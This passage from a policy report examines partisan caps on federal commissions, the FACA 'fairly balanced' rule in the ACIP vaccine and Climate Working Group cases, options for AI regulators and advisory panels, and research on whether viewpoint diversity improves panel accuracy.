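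Some of those ties surely stopped unfair cases, and others let real violations go. A count of split votes doesn't distinguish between them. But the rule isn't neutral between the parties' positions, because a tie always ends in no enforcement. Commissioners who want weaker enforcement need only three votes, while those who want stronger enforcement need four. In an agency that people needed permission from before acting, the same design would favor commissioners who want stricter regulation, because a tie would withhold permission.

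An even-numbered commission with a high voting threshold is also easy to disable. By May 2025 the FEC had only three members, after two Republicans left and President Trump dismissed a Democrat. With fewer than four commissioners, it could not take most official actions even if all three agreed.

### Are caps constitutional?

The main objection to party caps is that the Constitution already makes Senate confirmation the check on the president's choice of senior officers. In 1989 the Office of Legal Counsel argued that Congress may not add another by ruling out candidates because of their party. It listed party caps among ten kinds of provision that weaken the presidency and that the executive branch should resist.

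In 2015, Ronald Krotoszynski and two other legal scholars made a narrower argument, objecting to party caps only on commissions whose members the president couldn't fire. They argued that this combination forced presidents to carry out their duties through "political enemies".

Feinstein and Hemel think a cap has the opposite effect. If the SEC had no cap and a Democratic president had filled all five seats, a Republican successor would wait until the third year for a majority, because one term ends each year. If a cap had held the Democrats to three seats, the successor would gain a majority by replacing the first Democrat to leave. An earlier study of 12 capped agencies found that new presidents took 13 to 14 months on average to gain a majority from their own party, but 26 months to appoint a majority of the members themselves.

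Two lawsuits in the 1990s challenged the FEC's party cap, and both failed without a ruling on whether the cap was constitutional. The judges reasoned that the president might have appointed the same people without the cap, so nobody could show that it had affected the appointments.

Party caps can also be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to treat people differently because of their politics. The best-known case, *Carney v. Adams*, concerned judges in Delaware. The state's constitution limits each party to a bare majority on its main courts, and on three of them it also reserves the remaining seats for the other major party. James Adams, a lawyer who had left the Democratic Party to become an independent, sued because he couldn't be considered for those three courts. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 2019. It reasoned that a government may consider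 party when hiring people to make policy, but that judges don't make policy in that sense.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in December 2020 that Adams could not sue because he had not shown that he was ready to apply for a judgeship. It did not decide whether the rule was constitutional. Federal caps are easier to defend than Delaware's rule because they leave independents eligible. A law that reserved seats on an AI testing panel for Democrats and Republicans would be more open to legal challenge, especially if the members measured how models behave rather than set policy.

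### When the president can fire the minority

A party cap preserves a minority only if the minority's members can stay in office. The FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans when President Trump took office in January 2025. The Democratic chair resigned, as is customary, which left a 2–2 tie until the Senate could confirm a Republican replacement. In March, Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. His nominee would soon have given Republicans a 3–2 majority anyway, so he didn't need the firings to win control, but they left the commission without any Democrats.

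By law, the president could dismiss FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, but overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Writing for the Court, Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it for him must answer to him and be removable at will. Roberts wrote that Congress may not "saddle" the president "with those with whom he cannot work".

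The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes as now on "precarious legal footing." Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Trump had already fired Democrats at other agencies, including those that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products. On the day of the ruling, the Court also upheld protections for Federal Reserve governors, citing the Fed's distinct history. Commissioners at the SEC and FEC never had formal protection, Justice Gorsuch noted, though those agencies had generally been independent in practice.

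The cap survived the ruling. Cooley explains that whom a president may appoint and whom he may fire are separate questions, so he still can't put a fourth Republican on the FTC. The ruling also weakens one of the arguments against caps. Krotoszynski and his coauthors objected to combining a cap with protection from removal, and regulators like the FTC no longer have that protection. The broader objection from 1989 remains, and future challengers can quote the Court's line about saddling the president.

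In practice, though, the FTC's cap no longer guarantees any opposition commissioners. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that presidents can evade bipartisan requirements by firing every commissioner from the other party, citing the FTC as an example. LAist reported that nothing now prevents a president from leaving those seats vacant. In 2025, when the Court let Slaughter's firing stand while the case continued, Justice Kagan warned that the president could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

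The threat of firing also affects minority commissioners who keep their jobs. The commissioners in Feinstein and Hemel's data generally expected to serve out their terms, so they could dissent without much risk. A commissioner who can be fired for dissenting has a reason to keep quiet, and a president can keep the quiet ones to make a commission look bipartisan. The donation scores of such a commission might be as mixed as they were under Obama, while its minority members warned Congress far less often.

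### A capped regulator for AI

If Congress created a five-member AI commission on the FTC's model, with the power to set safety rules and fine developers, the president could almost certainly fire its members at will, because those powers are executive by the Supreme Court's definition. Members of a commission that only studied AI and reported to Congress might be harder to fire. The Court distinguished enforcement from work of "an investigative and informative nature" and did not settle how much protection from removal people doing such work may have.

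Even if no commissioners were fired, a party cap would probably produce less disagreement about AI than it does about broadcasting or labor. Caps work because party now predicts ideology, but party doesn't yet predict views on AI well. A president who opposed licensing AI models could look for a Democrat who also opposed it, much as Reagan could look for a conservative Democrat. The commissioners would then have a mix of views on taxes and abortion but might agree entirely about AI. Until the parties take opposite sides on AI, the gap of 0.8 under Carter and Reagan may be a better guide to how much commissioners would disagree about it than the gap of 1.9 under Obama.

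Congress could give the minority more power through the voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests setting a quorum, or requiring more than a simple majority to act. If no party could hold more than three of the five seats and every decision needed four votes, the president's party would always need at least one other commissioner. Firing the whole minority would then stop the commission from acting. The president could still look for a friendly independent, so the rule would work better if it required votes from members of both major parties. However, that requirement would invite the kind of First Amendment challenge that Adams brought in Delaware.

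A president's willingness to disable the commission would depend on whether companies need its approval before releasing a model. If they may release a model unless the commission objects, a president who dislikes regulation could disable the regulator by firing two commissioners. If they need approval first, the same firings would hold up every new model. That would help anyone who wants to stop the companies, but developers would press the president to fill the seats.

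Congress could avoid some of this by setting different thresholds for different decisions. For example, two commissioners could order a safety test and publish the result, while a fine or a ban would take four votes. A minority could then alert the public to a dangerous model but not block it, and the president's party alone could not punish a company. The president could still fire the two commissioners who ordered the test, but he would have to do so publicly.

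## The "fairly balanced" rule for advisory committees

Members of federal advisory committees never had the job protection that FTC commissioners lost in 2026, and an agency head can usually dismiss one member or the whole committee at any time. Few of these committees have a party cap, so anyone who thinks a committee is stacked must rely mainly on FACA's requirement that its membership be "fairly balanced". For decades the requirement had little force because judges disagreed about whether they could enforce it. In March 2026 a federal judge used it to suspend 13 of the 15 members of the committee that recommends vaccines to the US government.

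### What the law requires

FACA covers groups that the president, an agency or Congress sets up to get advice from people outside the government. Each committee needs a written charter that states its purpose, and must generally hold its meetings in public and let anyone inspect its records.

The balance clause covers a committee's functions as well as its points of view, so the views a committee needs depend on its job. A separate clause is meant to keep special interests, or the official who appoints the members, from improperly influencing the advice.

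FACA doesn't specify who chooses a committee's members. Congress sometimes decides that for a particular committee, but usually the head of an agency picks its advisers. The official who applies the balance rule is then the same one it is supposed to restrain.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the committees, has regulations that add some detail. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), the vaccine ruling, quotes the main ones. An agency should consider which groups a committee's advice could affect, decide what expertise and perspectives it needs, and then search widely for candidates. A technical committee should include people whose qualifications are relevant to its tasks. In December 2025 the GSA dropped a requirement that agencies write a "membership balance plan" when they create or renew a committee. That will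 make new committees harder to challenge, because a court may no longer have the agency's own definition of balance to judge the committee against.

Congress can be much more specific. Its 2009 tobacco law gave the Food and Drug Administration a scientific committee whose nine voting members were seven health professionals, a government employee and a member of the public. The committee also had three nonvoting seats, two for tobacco manufacturers and one for growers. In 2010 the parent company of Philip Morris still objected to four voting members who had worked as expert witnesses against tobacco companies or as consultants to makers of products that help people quit smoking.

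### Can a court enforce it?

FACA doesn't explicitly give anyone the right to sue over a committee's balance. Challengers instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside unlawful agency actions. But the APA doesn't allow review when Congress has given an agency so much discretion that a court has "no meaningful standard" for judging the agency's action. Courts have disagreed about whether "fairly balanced" is a meaningful standard.

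In an early case, *National Anti-Hunger Coalition* (1983), groups representing people on food aid wanted seats on a committee of business executives that President Reagan had asked to find savings in government, because cuts could affect their members. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them because the committee's job was to apply private-sector management to government costs, which made executives a reasonable choice. But the court also remarked that the balance clause was meant to give people directly affected by a committee's work some representation, which suggested that a stronger case might succeed.

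The same court addressed the question directly in 1989, in the food-safety case in which Judge Silberman remarked on "virtually infinite" points of view. Of the committee's 18 members, six worked in the food industry, six worked for federal agencies, two were academics, two were researchers from private firms and two were state officials. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that none of them was a consumer representative with expertise in public health.

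Silberman thought judges should not decide whether a committee was fairly balanced. *The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* (Walters, 2012) recounts his argument that even "consumer representative" was a political category. The term usually meant someone who wanted more regulation, although an opponent of regulation might also sincerely believe that free markets serve consumers best. Judge Friedman thought courts could review a committee's balance but should leave nearly all of the choice to the official and step in only if industry was the sole group represented. The third judge was also willing to review balance, so two of the three thought courts could hear such a claim, but Public Citizen still lost.

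Other appeals courts have since split:

| Appeals court | Case | Can judges review balance? |
|---|---|---|
| Eleventh Circuit | *Alabama-Tombigbee Rivers Coalition* (1994) | Apparently yes, though the court didn't specify whether the balance clause was among the provisions the agency had broken |
| Fifth Circuit | *Cargill* (1999) | Yes, but with a lot of deference to the agency |
| Tenth Circuit | *Colorado Environmental Coalition* (2004) | Yes |
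| Ninth Circuit | *Center for Policy Analysis on Trade and Health* (2008) | No |
| First Circuit | *Union of Concerned Scientists* (2020) | Yes |

Trial judges in Washington mostly followed Silberman for years. In 2020, however, one ruled against a Justice Department commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement, reasoning that Congress had passed FACA to limit officials' discretion. The commission came close to Friedman's extreme case because one group held every seat.

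Walters, then a law student at the University of Michigan, thought both sides of the split had misread the clause as requiring the right mix of people. In his view, that reading forced judges either to make a political choice or to give up. He proposed that courts instead check whether the committee's record covers all the relevant viewpoints. Judges already do something similar when they check whether an agency considered the important objections to a new regulation. On this reading, the food-safety committee could have met its duty without a consumer representative if it had dealt seriously with the arguments one would have made.

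Under the proposal, nobody would have to sort members into camps. But it would do little against a committee that has already made up its mind, since the members could summarize the opposing case fairly and then vote against it. A court also couldn't step in until the committee had produced a record to examine. Officials who wanted a particular answer could still appoint people likely to give it, as long as the paperwork was thorough.

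### Advisers lean toward the president's party

If the balance rule worked as a check on ideology, committees would have much the same political makeup whichever party held the White House. Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, tested this with the method they had used on regulatory commissions. They randomly sampled more than 1,000 committee members across 21 years and four administrations and estimated each person's politics from campaign donations.

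The committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. Members' views followed the president's party rather than the sitting Congress or the one that had created the committee. Feinstein and Hemel conclude that FACA does not seem to have stopped presidents from surrounding themselves with advisers who agree with them.

This doesn't prove that the committees broke the law. FACA doesn't mention parties, and individual committees can include a wide range of opinion even if their members lean one way on average. Presidents may not be the only cause of the lean. Scientists who dislike an administration may turn down invitations to advise it, which would produce a lean even if officials invited people from both sides equally. Still, a general duty to be fair has not produced political balance, while numerical party caps have put real opponents on regulatory commissions,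 at least since the parties sorted by ideology.

Feinstein and Hemel also found that Republican appointees were more likely to convene committees on policy at agencies where the permanent staff leaned liberal, and Democratic appointees at agencies where the staff leaned conservative. They call the advisers a "shallow state" because the advisers come and go with elections, and argue that political appointees use them as a counterweight to the "deep state" of career officials. In one case study, President George W. Bush's appointees used a committee on childhood lead poisoning to overcome opposition from career staff. In another, under President Obama, staff at the immigration enforcement agency thwarted a committee's plans to reform family detention.

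Their finding complicates the case for balancing each committee. If an agency's staff lean one way and its advisers lean the other, the official in charge may hear a wider range of views than a balanced committee alone would provide. This is a reasonable defense of a tilted committee if the staff are free to disagree, but a poor one if the administration has also replaced or silenced them, because the committee then repeats what the official already thinks. In either case, Congress gains little from a tilted committee. Feinstein and Hemel suggest that Congress would get more help overseeing agencies if it set specific criteria for members, such as partisan balance.

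### The vaccine committee

The most important test of the balance rule so far concerns the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which has recommended vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964. Its advice has unusual legal force because once the CDC adopts a recommendation, most insurers must cover the vaccine at no charge. The list of recommended vaccines also determines which ones Medicaid and a federal program for low-income children provide.

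On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members. He announced the first replacements two days later and added others in September and January. The new committee voted to stop recommending flu shots containing the preservative thimerosal. It also ended the routine recommendation of COVID-19 vaccines, leaving the decision to patients and doctors. It voted 8 to 3 to do much the same for hepatitis B shots for newborns whose mothers test negative.

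The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued Kennedy over COVID-19 vaccines, and in November 2025 they added a challenge to the new committee. They argued that its members lacked the necessary expertise and that most shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines. The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds.

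On March 16, 2026, Murphy issued a preliminary ruling for the medical groups, finding that they would probably win their case. He first considered the committee's function, which is to advise on the use of vaccines, and then its charter, which Kennedy had signed. The charter calls for members who know about immunization and public health, have used vaccines in clinical practice, have done vaccine research, or can assess whether vaccines are safe and effective.

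Murphy found that, even on the most generous reading, only six of the 15 members had "any meaningful experience in vaccines". The six included two members he assumed were qualified because Kennedy had appointed them after the medical groups filed their request. Of the 13 members he examined, he found no evidence in the record that six had vaccine expertise, including a psychiatrist, a heart specialist and a transplant surgeon. Three more had some relevant experience but not enough. One of those three was a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines, both within months of his appointment.

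Murphy's central holding was that the committee had to reflect the range of views among vaccine experts. A committee made up largely of non-experts couldn't be balanced in that sense, because its members' opinions, however varied, did not come from the "relevant expert community". He therefore didn't have to rule on whether the members were against vaccines, and he avoided Silberman's objection because he never had to sort opinions into camps.

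But the outcome depends heavily on which expert community the court chooses. One of the three members whose experience Murphy found insufficient was an epidemiologist with more than 20 years of research on tuberculosis and other infectious diseases. She would probably count as an expert if the standard were public health. Murphy wrote that ACIP was not just a committee of public health experts but one "specifically dedicated" to vaccines. The charter supports that reading, but the more narrowly a court defines the field, the more likely its experts are to share a blind spot.

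Murphy relied on the selection process as well. Finding new members had traditionally taken about two years and involved a wide call for nominations, letters of recommendation and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy's department took less than four months and published no call for nominations. Murphy treated these shortcuts as strong evidence that Kennedy had paid little attention to balance. He also found that the department had acted arbitrarily, because it never explained why it had departed from its own charter and balance plan. An agency could comply with that part of the ruling by giving good reasons for its choices, without changing any members.

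### The government's case on appeal

The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members. It did not appeal Murphy's rulings blocking the committee's votes and a separate January 2026 decision to cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11.

In their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), Justice Department lawyers argue that the medical groups had no right to sue over the appointments. They say the committee's makeup harms nobody because ACIP's recommendations have no effect until the CDC's director adopts them. For the same reason, they argue, an appointment isn't a "final agency action", the only kind a court can review under the APA. In their view, anyone harmed should challenge the director's decision instead.

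The medical groups had helped set up this argument when Murphy asked whether a 2025 Supreme Court decision meant that FACA no longer covered ACIP. They answered that it still did, because ACIP remained mainly advisory and its recommendations took effect only when the director adopted them. When challengers to any influential committee stress that it only advises, they strengthen their case that FACA applies but make it harder to show that the committee's membership hurt them.

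Murphy answered that Congress wrote the balance clause to protect people with a direct interest in a committee's work, so leaving them with an unbalanced committee is itself an injury. If the appeals court rejects that view, the rule will matter mostly after an agency has acted on a committee's advice, when opponents could argue that the advice was tainted. Advice that shaped a decision without appearing in the official explanation would be very hard to challenge.

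Woodward and Zorn also object that Murphy reviewed the members' qualifications one by one without identifying a legal standard. They call this approach a template for "judicial credentialing" of committees across the government. They have a point about the standard, because Murphy promised some deference to the agency but didn't explain how many experts would have been enough, and he wrote that he was not applying a mathematical formula. An official trying to comply would learn little from the ruling except that six out of 15 was too few and that the process mattered.

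The two sides also disagreed about the remedy. The medical groups wanted Murphy to stop the committee from meeting. The government wanted him, if he found a problem, to suspend only as many members as needed to restore balance. Murphy thought that suspending only some members would amount to choosing the committee himself by veto. He suspended all 13, including some whose qualifications he had not faulted, because the whole process appeared flawed. He left the department free to appoint a lawful committee.

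Three judges of the First Circuit heard the appeal on October 6, 2026. Reuters reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that Chief Judge Barron complained that Murphy hadn't explained in the order why the law allowed him to block the appointees. Barron also said it was "hard to know precisely" what harm the block was meant to address (Raymond, 2026). His doubts were about the remedy, so the court could restore the members and still leave the balance rule enforceable.

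ACIP had not met since the March ruling and had canceled two meetings. The government's lawyer told the judges that Kennedy was reluctant to name new members in case Murphy blocked them too. The Associated Press reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) that the FDA had recently approved a flu vaccine that tested well in older adults, but the CDC's recommendations had stalled. On November 10, an Infectious Diseases Society of America publication still described the situation as open in *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

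The stalemate shows that enforcing balance can do harm. Suspending an unbalanced committee leaves no committee, which is more harmful the more important the committee is. Kennedy could have reduced the risk of another block by advertising the seats and choosing people who clearly met the charter's criteria. However, the traditional process would have taken about two years, and the law doesn't require a secretary who is content without a committee to hurry.

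Kennedy's department can also change the standard. After the ruling it issued a new charter, which critics fear will help him restrict access to vaccines further, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*. Murphy measured the committee against a charter and a balance plan that the department had written. If an agency can widen its definition of relevant expertise and then appoint people who fit it, a challenger can rely only on the text of FACA. A court could still reject a charter that had little to do with the committee's job, but it would have to make more of the judgment itself, which Silberman thought judges couldn't do.

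### The Climate Working Group

Another case from the same federal court in Massachusetts was easier, because the agency had hardly tried to follow FACA. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers, all known for doubting mainstream views of the dangers of climate change, to write a report on greenhouse gases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited their work when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that these gases endanger the public. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August, and the Energy Department disbanded the group the next month.

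In January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the department had violated FACA. The group had worked without the open meetings and public records that the law requires. Young therefore didn't have to decide what mix of opinions among climate scientists would make a fair committee. Secrecy is much easier to prove than imbalance, and it is often the better ground for a lawsuit when an official has picked a few allies to write a report quickly.

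The five researchers also differ from the vaccine advisers in their expertise. Most of them had long careers in climate science, so a judge couldn't easily dismiss them as non-experts. The complaint was that they all came from one small part of the field. A committee like that would pass Murphy's test, which is whether members belong to the relevant expert community. To find the imbalance, a court would also have to ask whether the members reflected the range of opinion within that community.

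Winning did not stop the EPA from withdrawing the endangerment finding in February 2026. The agency based its decision on its reading of the Clean Air Act instead of on the group's report. A court can stop an agency from relying on a committee's work, as a court in Montana did with the Interior Department in 2019, but it can't stop the agency from reaching the same result for other reasons.

### Advisers on AI

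Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in a law passed at the start of 2021 and set more detailed membership rules than FACA does. The secretary of commerce appoints the members, who must offer "broad and interdisciplinary expertise and perspectives". They are to come from universities, companies in different industries, federal laboratories and nonprofit groups, including groups that work on civil rights and disability rights. The secretary must also consider recommendations from Congress, industry and others, but the law sets no requirement about members' political party.

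A list like this makes a legal challenge simpler. If a secretary appointed only executives, a judge could compare the roster with the law and see which categories were missing, without deciding what a fair range of opinion on AI would be. The list is less useful against a subtler bias, since a secretary could appoint a professor, a lab scientist and a nonprofit director who all opposed regulating AI.

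In October 2026 the White House asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) to report to its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on the risks of AI. President Trump had re-established PCAST by executive order in January 2025, with up to 24 members. In March 2026 he named the first 13 members from outside the government, nearly all of them technology executives or investors. They included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The physicist John Martinis was the only one known mainly for scientific research.

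A group challenging PCAST's balance would first have to find an action that a court can review. The health secretary appointed ACIP's members, but the president appoints PCAST's, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the APA. That holding may defeat a direct challenge to the appointments. The group would probably have to sue an agency that supported PCAST or acted on its report, and show that the report contributed to a decision that harmed the group. It would also have a better chance in Boston than in San Francisco, where Ninth Circuit precedent would end the case.

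The challengers would then have to persuade the court to define PCAST's function narrowly. The council advises on science and technology in general, and a group of executives with experience in chips, software and energy is defensible for that job, much as Reagan's cost-cutters were in 1983. They would argue that a council asked to assess AI risk has a more specific function, and needs members who study how AI systems fail or who represent the people likely to be hurt. The government would reply that PCAST can consult such people without making them members.

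Murphy's reasoning would be of limited help to anyone challenging PCAST's membership, because several members run companies that build AI or the chips it runs on, and a judge would hesitate to call them unqualified to discuss it. The stronger complaint is that most members have a financial interest in how strictly the government treats AI. The 2020 policing case is the better precedent for that complaint, because one profession held every seat on that panel. But Friedman's version of the test depends on whether industry is the only group represented, so a single independent scientist might satisfy it.

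Challengers would gain little by showing that PCAST leaned Republican, because the courts have not read a party requirement into FACA. They would need to name a relevant point of view that nobody on the council held and explain why a report on AI risk could not be fair without it. They could do this fairly easily for the view, held by some researchers, that advanced AI may escape human control. It would be harder if one of the executives on the council had publicly expressed that view, because the government could then claim that it was already represented.

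## Does a mix of views make a panel more accurate?

Courts can judge whether a committee is fairly balanced without deciding whether its advice is right. Anyone who has to act on the advice cares more about its accuracy, and simple algebra shows how disagreement among members affects that accuracy.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose five people estimate what percentage of dangerous requests an AI model will answer, and tests later put the true figure at 20. If the panel's answer is the average of the five estimates, then:

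panel's squared error = members' average squared error − variance of the estimates

The panel's squared error is the square of the distance between its average estimate and the true value. The members' average squared error is the average of the squared distances between each member's estimate and the true value. The variance, which measures how much the members disagree, is the average squared distance between each estimate and the panel's average.

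The formula comes from splitting each member's error into the panel's error, which all members share, and the member's distance from the panel's average. Squaring the members' errors and averaging them gives the panel's squared error plus the variance. The cross terms cancel because the distances above and below an average add up to zero.

This result is known as the diversity prediction theorem. According to *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable*, the social scientist Scott Page concluded from it that a crowd beats its average member by more when its members are more diverse.

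If the true value is 20 and five panel members estimate 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34, their average of 30 is 10 too high. Their errors can't offset each other because they all err in the same direction. If two informed opponents who estimate 8 and 10 replace the two highest members, the average falls to 20.4. The newcomers are only slightly more accurate as individuals, missing by 12 and 10 while the people they replaced missed by 12 and 14, but they improve the average because they err in the opposite direction from the remaining members.

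A different panel estimates 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, so its average of 20 is exactly right. Suppose a new rule reserves two seats for a neglected viewpoint, and people who estimate 60 and 70 replace the two members with the highest estimates. The average rises to 37.4.

| Estimates (true value 20) | Average | Median | Members' average squared error | Variance | Panel's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
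| 26, 28, 30, 32, 34 | 30 | 30 | 108 | 8 | 100 |
| 26, 28, 30, 8, 10 | 20.4 | 26 | 88.8 | 88.64 | 0.16 |
| 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 18, 19, 20, 60, 70 | 37.4 | 20 | 821 | 518.24 | 302.76 |

Both replacements made the panel far more diverse. In the accurate panel, though, the members' errors grew by more than the variance did. The formula guarantees that a panel's average will be at least as good as its typical member, but a diverse panel can still do worse than a uniform one. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) warns that the theorem offers "no clue at all" about how accurate the group's estimate will be. In its experiments, people estimated the number of candies in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. It concluded that crowds seem wise mainly because people pay attention to the successes.

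### When opponents help

Opponents improve a panel's average when the existing members share a bias and the opponents err in the opposite direction. If the bias is large, opponents can help even if their own estimates are poor. Two people who answered zero would have moved the first panel's average from 30 to 16.8, which is much closer to 20.

But that would have been luck. If the true figure had been 30, the original panel would have been exactly right, and including opponents at 8 and 10 would have lowered its estimate to 20.4. Whoever chooses the panel doesn't know the true figure, so they can't tell which case applies. The best available protection is evidence that people on both sides know something about the question, such as relevant research or a record of good forecasts. A rule based only on party or viewpoint doesn't provide that evidence.

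*When is a crowd wise?* (2014) concludes that the best judge to add to a crowd is the one who differs most from the others. This is good advice only if the candidates are about equally accurate, because the members at 60 and 70 differed most from their colleagues. The paper also measures the trade-off between accuracy and diversity, and finds that a weighted combination of everyone's judgments is almost always better than trying to pick the single best member, even when the members are biased.

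The method of combining views also matters. The median, or middle estimate, is unaffected by how far out the extreme estimates are. It stayed at 20 when the members at 60 and 70 joined, and it would also limit the effect of someone exaggerating on purpose. But a panel that uses the median loses most of the benefit of adding informed opponents. When they joined the first panel, the average came within half a point of the truth, but the median only moved from 30 to 26 because three of the five members still had estimates that were too high.

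So the average is the better choice if the people in the balancing seats are well informed, and the median is safer if they might not be. The median protects a panel from badly mistaken members only while they are a minority. If three of five members are badly mistaken and the estimates are 18, 19, 60, 60 and 70, the median is 60.

Many panels negotiate a text or vote instead of combining numbers. A vote on whether a model is safe enough ignores how far apart the members are, much as a median does, and a negotiated text can give extra weight to the most stubborn member. The theorem doesn't apply to either method, although the basic idea of offsetting errors still does.

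### Do experts' politics change their findings?

Political balance can offset errors only if experts' politics push their factual answers in different directions. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Before the teams started, the organizers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, with estimates that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

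Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, compared those answers with the researchers' opinions. They classified 31 teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration. The average estimated effect of immigration on support for social programs was 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams. These differences are small, but about 12 percent of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and statistically significant, compared with about 3 percent of the pro-immigration teams' estimates.

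The gap grew to 0.085 once Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience. That is like moving from the 16th percentile of all the estimates to the 63rd. They traced about two-thirds of the gap to combinations of five technical choices, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals, and whether to include every available country. None of these choices is obviously political, so a reader of one team's paper would have had trouble spotting any bias.

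Advocates of viewpoint diversity quickly cited the result. In *Scientists Are People*, an article for the campaign group Heterodox Academy, Selterman (2026) presented it as a sign that scholars' opinions can shape their conclusions.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) seriously challenge this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the numbers but found that the result depended on how Borjas and Breznau had sorted teams by discipline. The adjustment for discipline compares teams only with others of the same disciplinary makeup, so a team alone in its category drops out. Four teams with 80 estimates dropped out this way, and their results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When those teams were included, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

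Auspurg and Brüderl also ran 84 versions of the analysis, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. The effect was significant only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions and found an effect in 88 percent. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), they called the claim of a coding error false and stood by their conclusions.

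The critics have the stronger argument, at least about how much the result can show. Borjas and Breznau acknowledged in their original paper that the large effect appears only after the adjustment for discipline, that they had very few anti-immigration teams, and that nobody had assigned researchers' opinions at random. The experiment is much better evidence that competent teams can get very different answers from the same data than it is that politics explains the differences.

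Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that a politically mixed panel would be more accurate. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for social programs, so we can't tell which teams came closest. Other researchers in the experiment scored each team's methods without knowing whose they were. On a standardized scale, moderate teams averaged 0.35, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. This could be a reason to fill a panel with moderates instead of equal numbers from each side. But the reviewers may have preferred conventional methods, as Borjas and Breznau point out, and conventional methods can be wrong.

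It also isn't clear which answer a pro-immigration researcher would want. A reader of the blog post commented that his libertarian friends favor immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare programs, while many academics on the left hope for the opposite. Someone choosing a panel to offset political bias would have to predict how each member's politics will affect their judgment on each question, and on a new subject like AI that will often be guesswork.

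### Politically mixed teams on Wikipedia

In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied teamwork rather than separate estimates, using about 230,000 English-language Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred each editor's politics from how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism or American liberalism, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They called a team polarized if its editors' scores had a high variance. An algorithm trained on Wikipedia editors' ratings sorted the articles into six quality classes.

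Polarized teams had better articles in all three subjects, even after Shi and colleagues accounted for each article's length, its number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. Teams whose members leaned one way on average had worse articles. A one-unit rise in variance multiplied the odds of a higher quality class by nearly 19 for political articles and by about two for social issues and science.

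The figure of 19 is for a one-unit rise in variance, which covers the entire scale, from a team whose members all have the same score to one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. Under the same model, a team whose variance rose by that much would have about 12 percent better odds of a higher class for political articles and 3 percent better odds for science.

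On the articles' discussion pages, the most polarized teams covered a slightly narrower range of topics than the least polarized ones but used a much more varied vocabulary, which suggests they argued about the same few issues from different angles. They also argued at greater length, with fewer abusive comments, and more often cited Wikipedia's rules, such as the one requiring a neutral point of view. The worst fights happened where a lone editor took on a like-minded group, and often ended with an editor being banned. A panel with one token dissenter might have similar fights.

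This result may not apply directly to panels, because Wikipedia's editors choose what to work on, and those who stay to argue with opponents may be unusually patient or well informed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that mixed teams might not do any better if their members were assigned at random. Their measure of editors' politics is also rough. Among the 28 American editors they could check, it correlated at only 0.35 with the party the editors named in a survey. Editors who wrote little about politics got scores near zero, so polarized teams may appear to outperform moderate ones partly because their editors are more committed.

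The algorithm measured article quality rather than truth, and it matched human editors' exact rating only 63 percent of the time. Still, the people in the study had real disagreements over a shared text, which is closer to a panel's work than guessing the number of candies in a jar. The study also suggests that a mixed panel needs rules of evidence that both sides accept and someone with the power to enforce them.

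### Can a one-party group correct itself?

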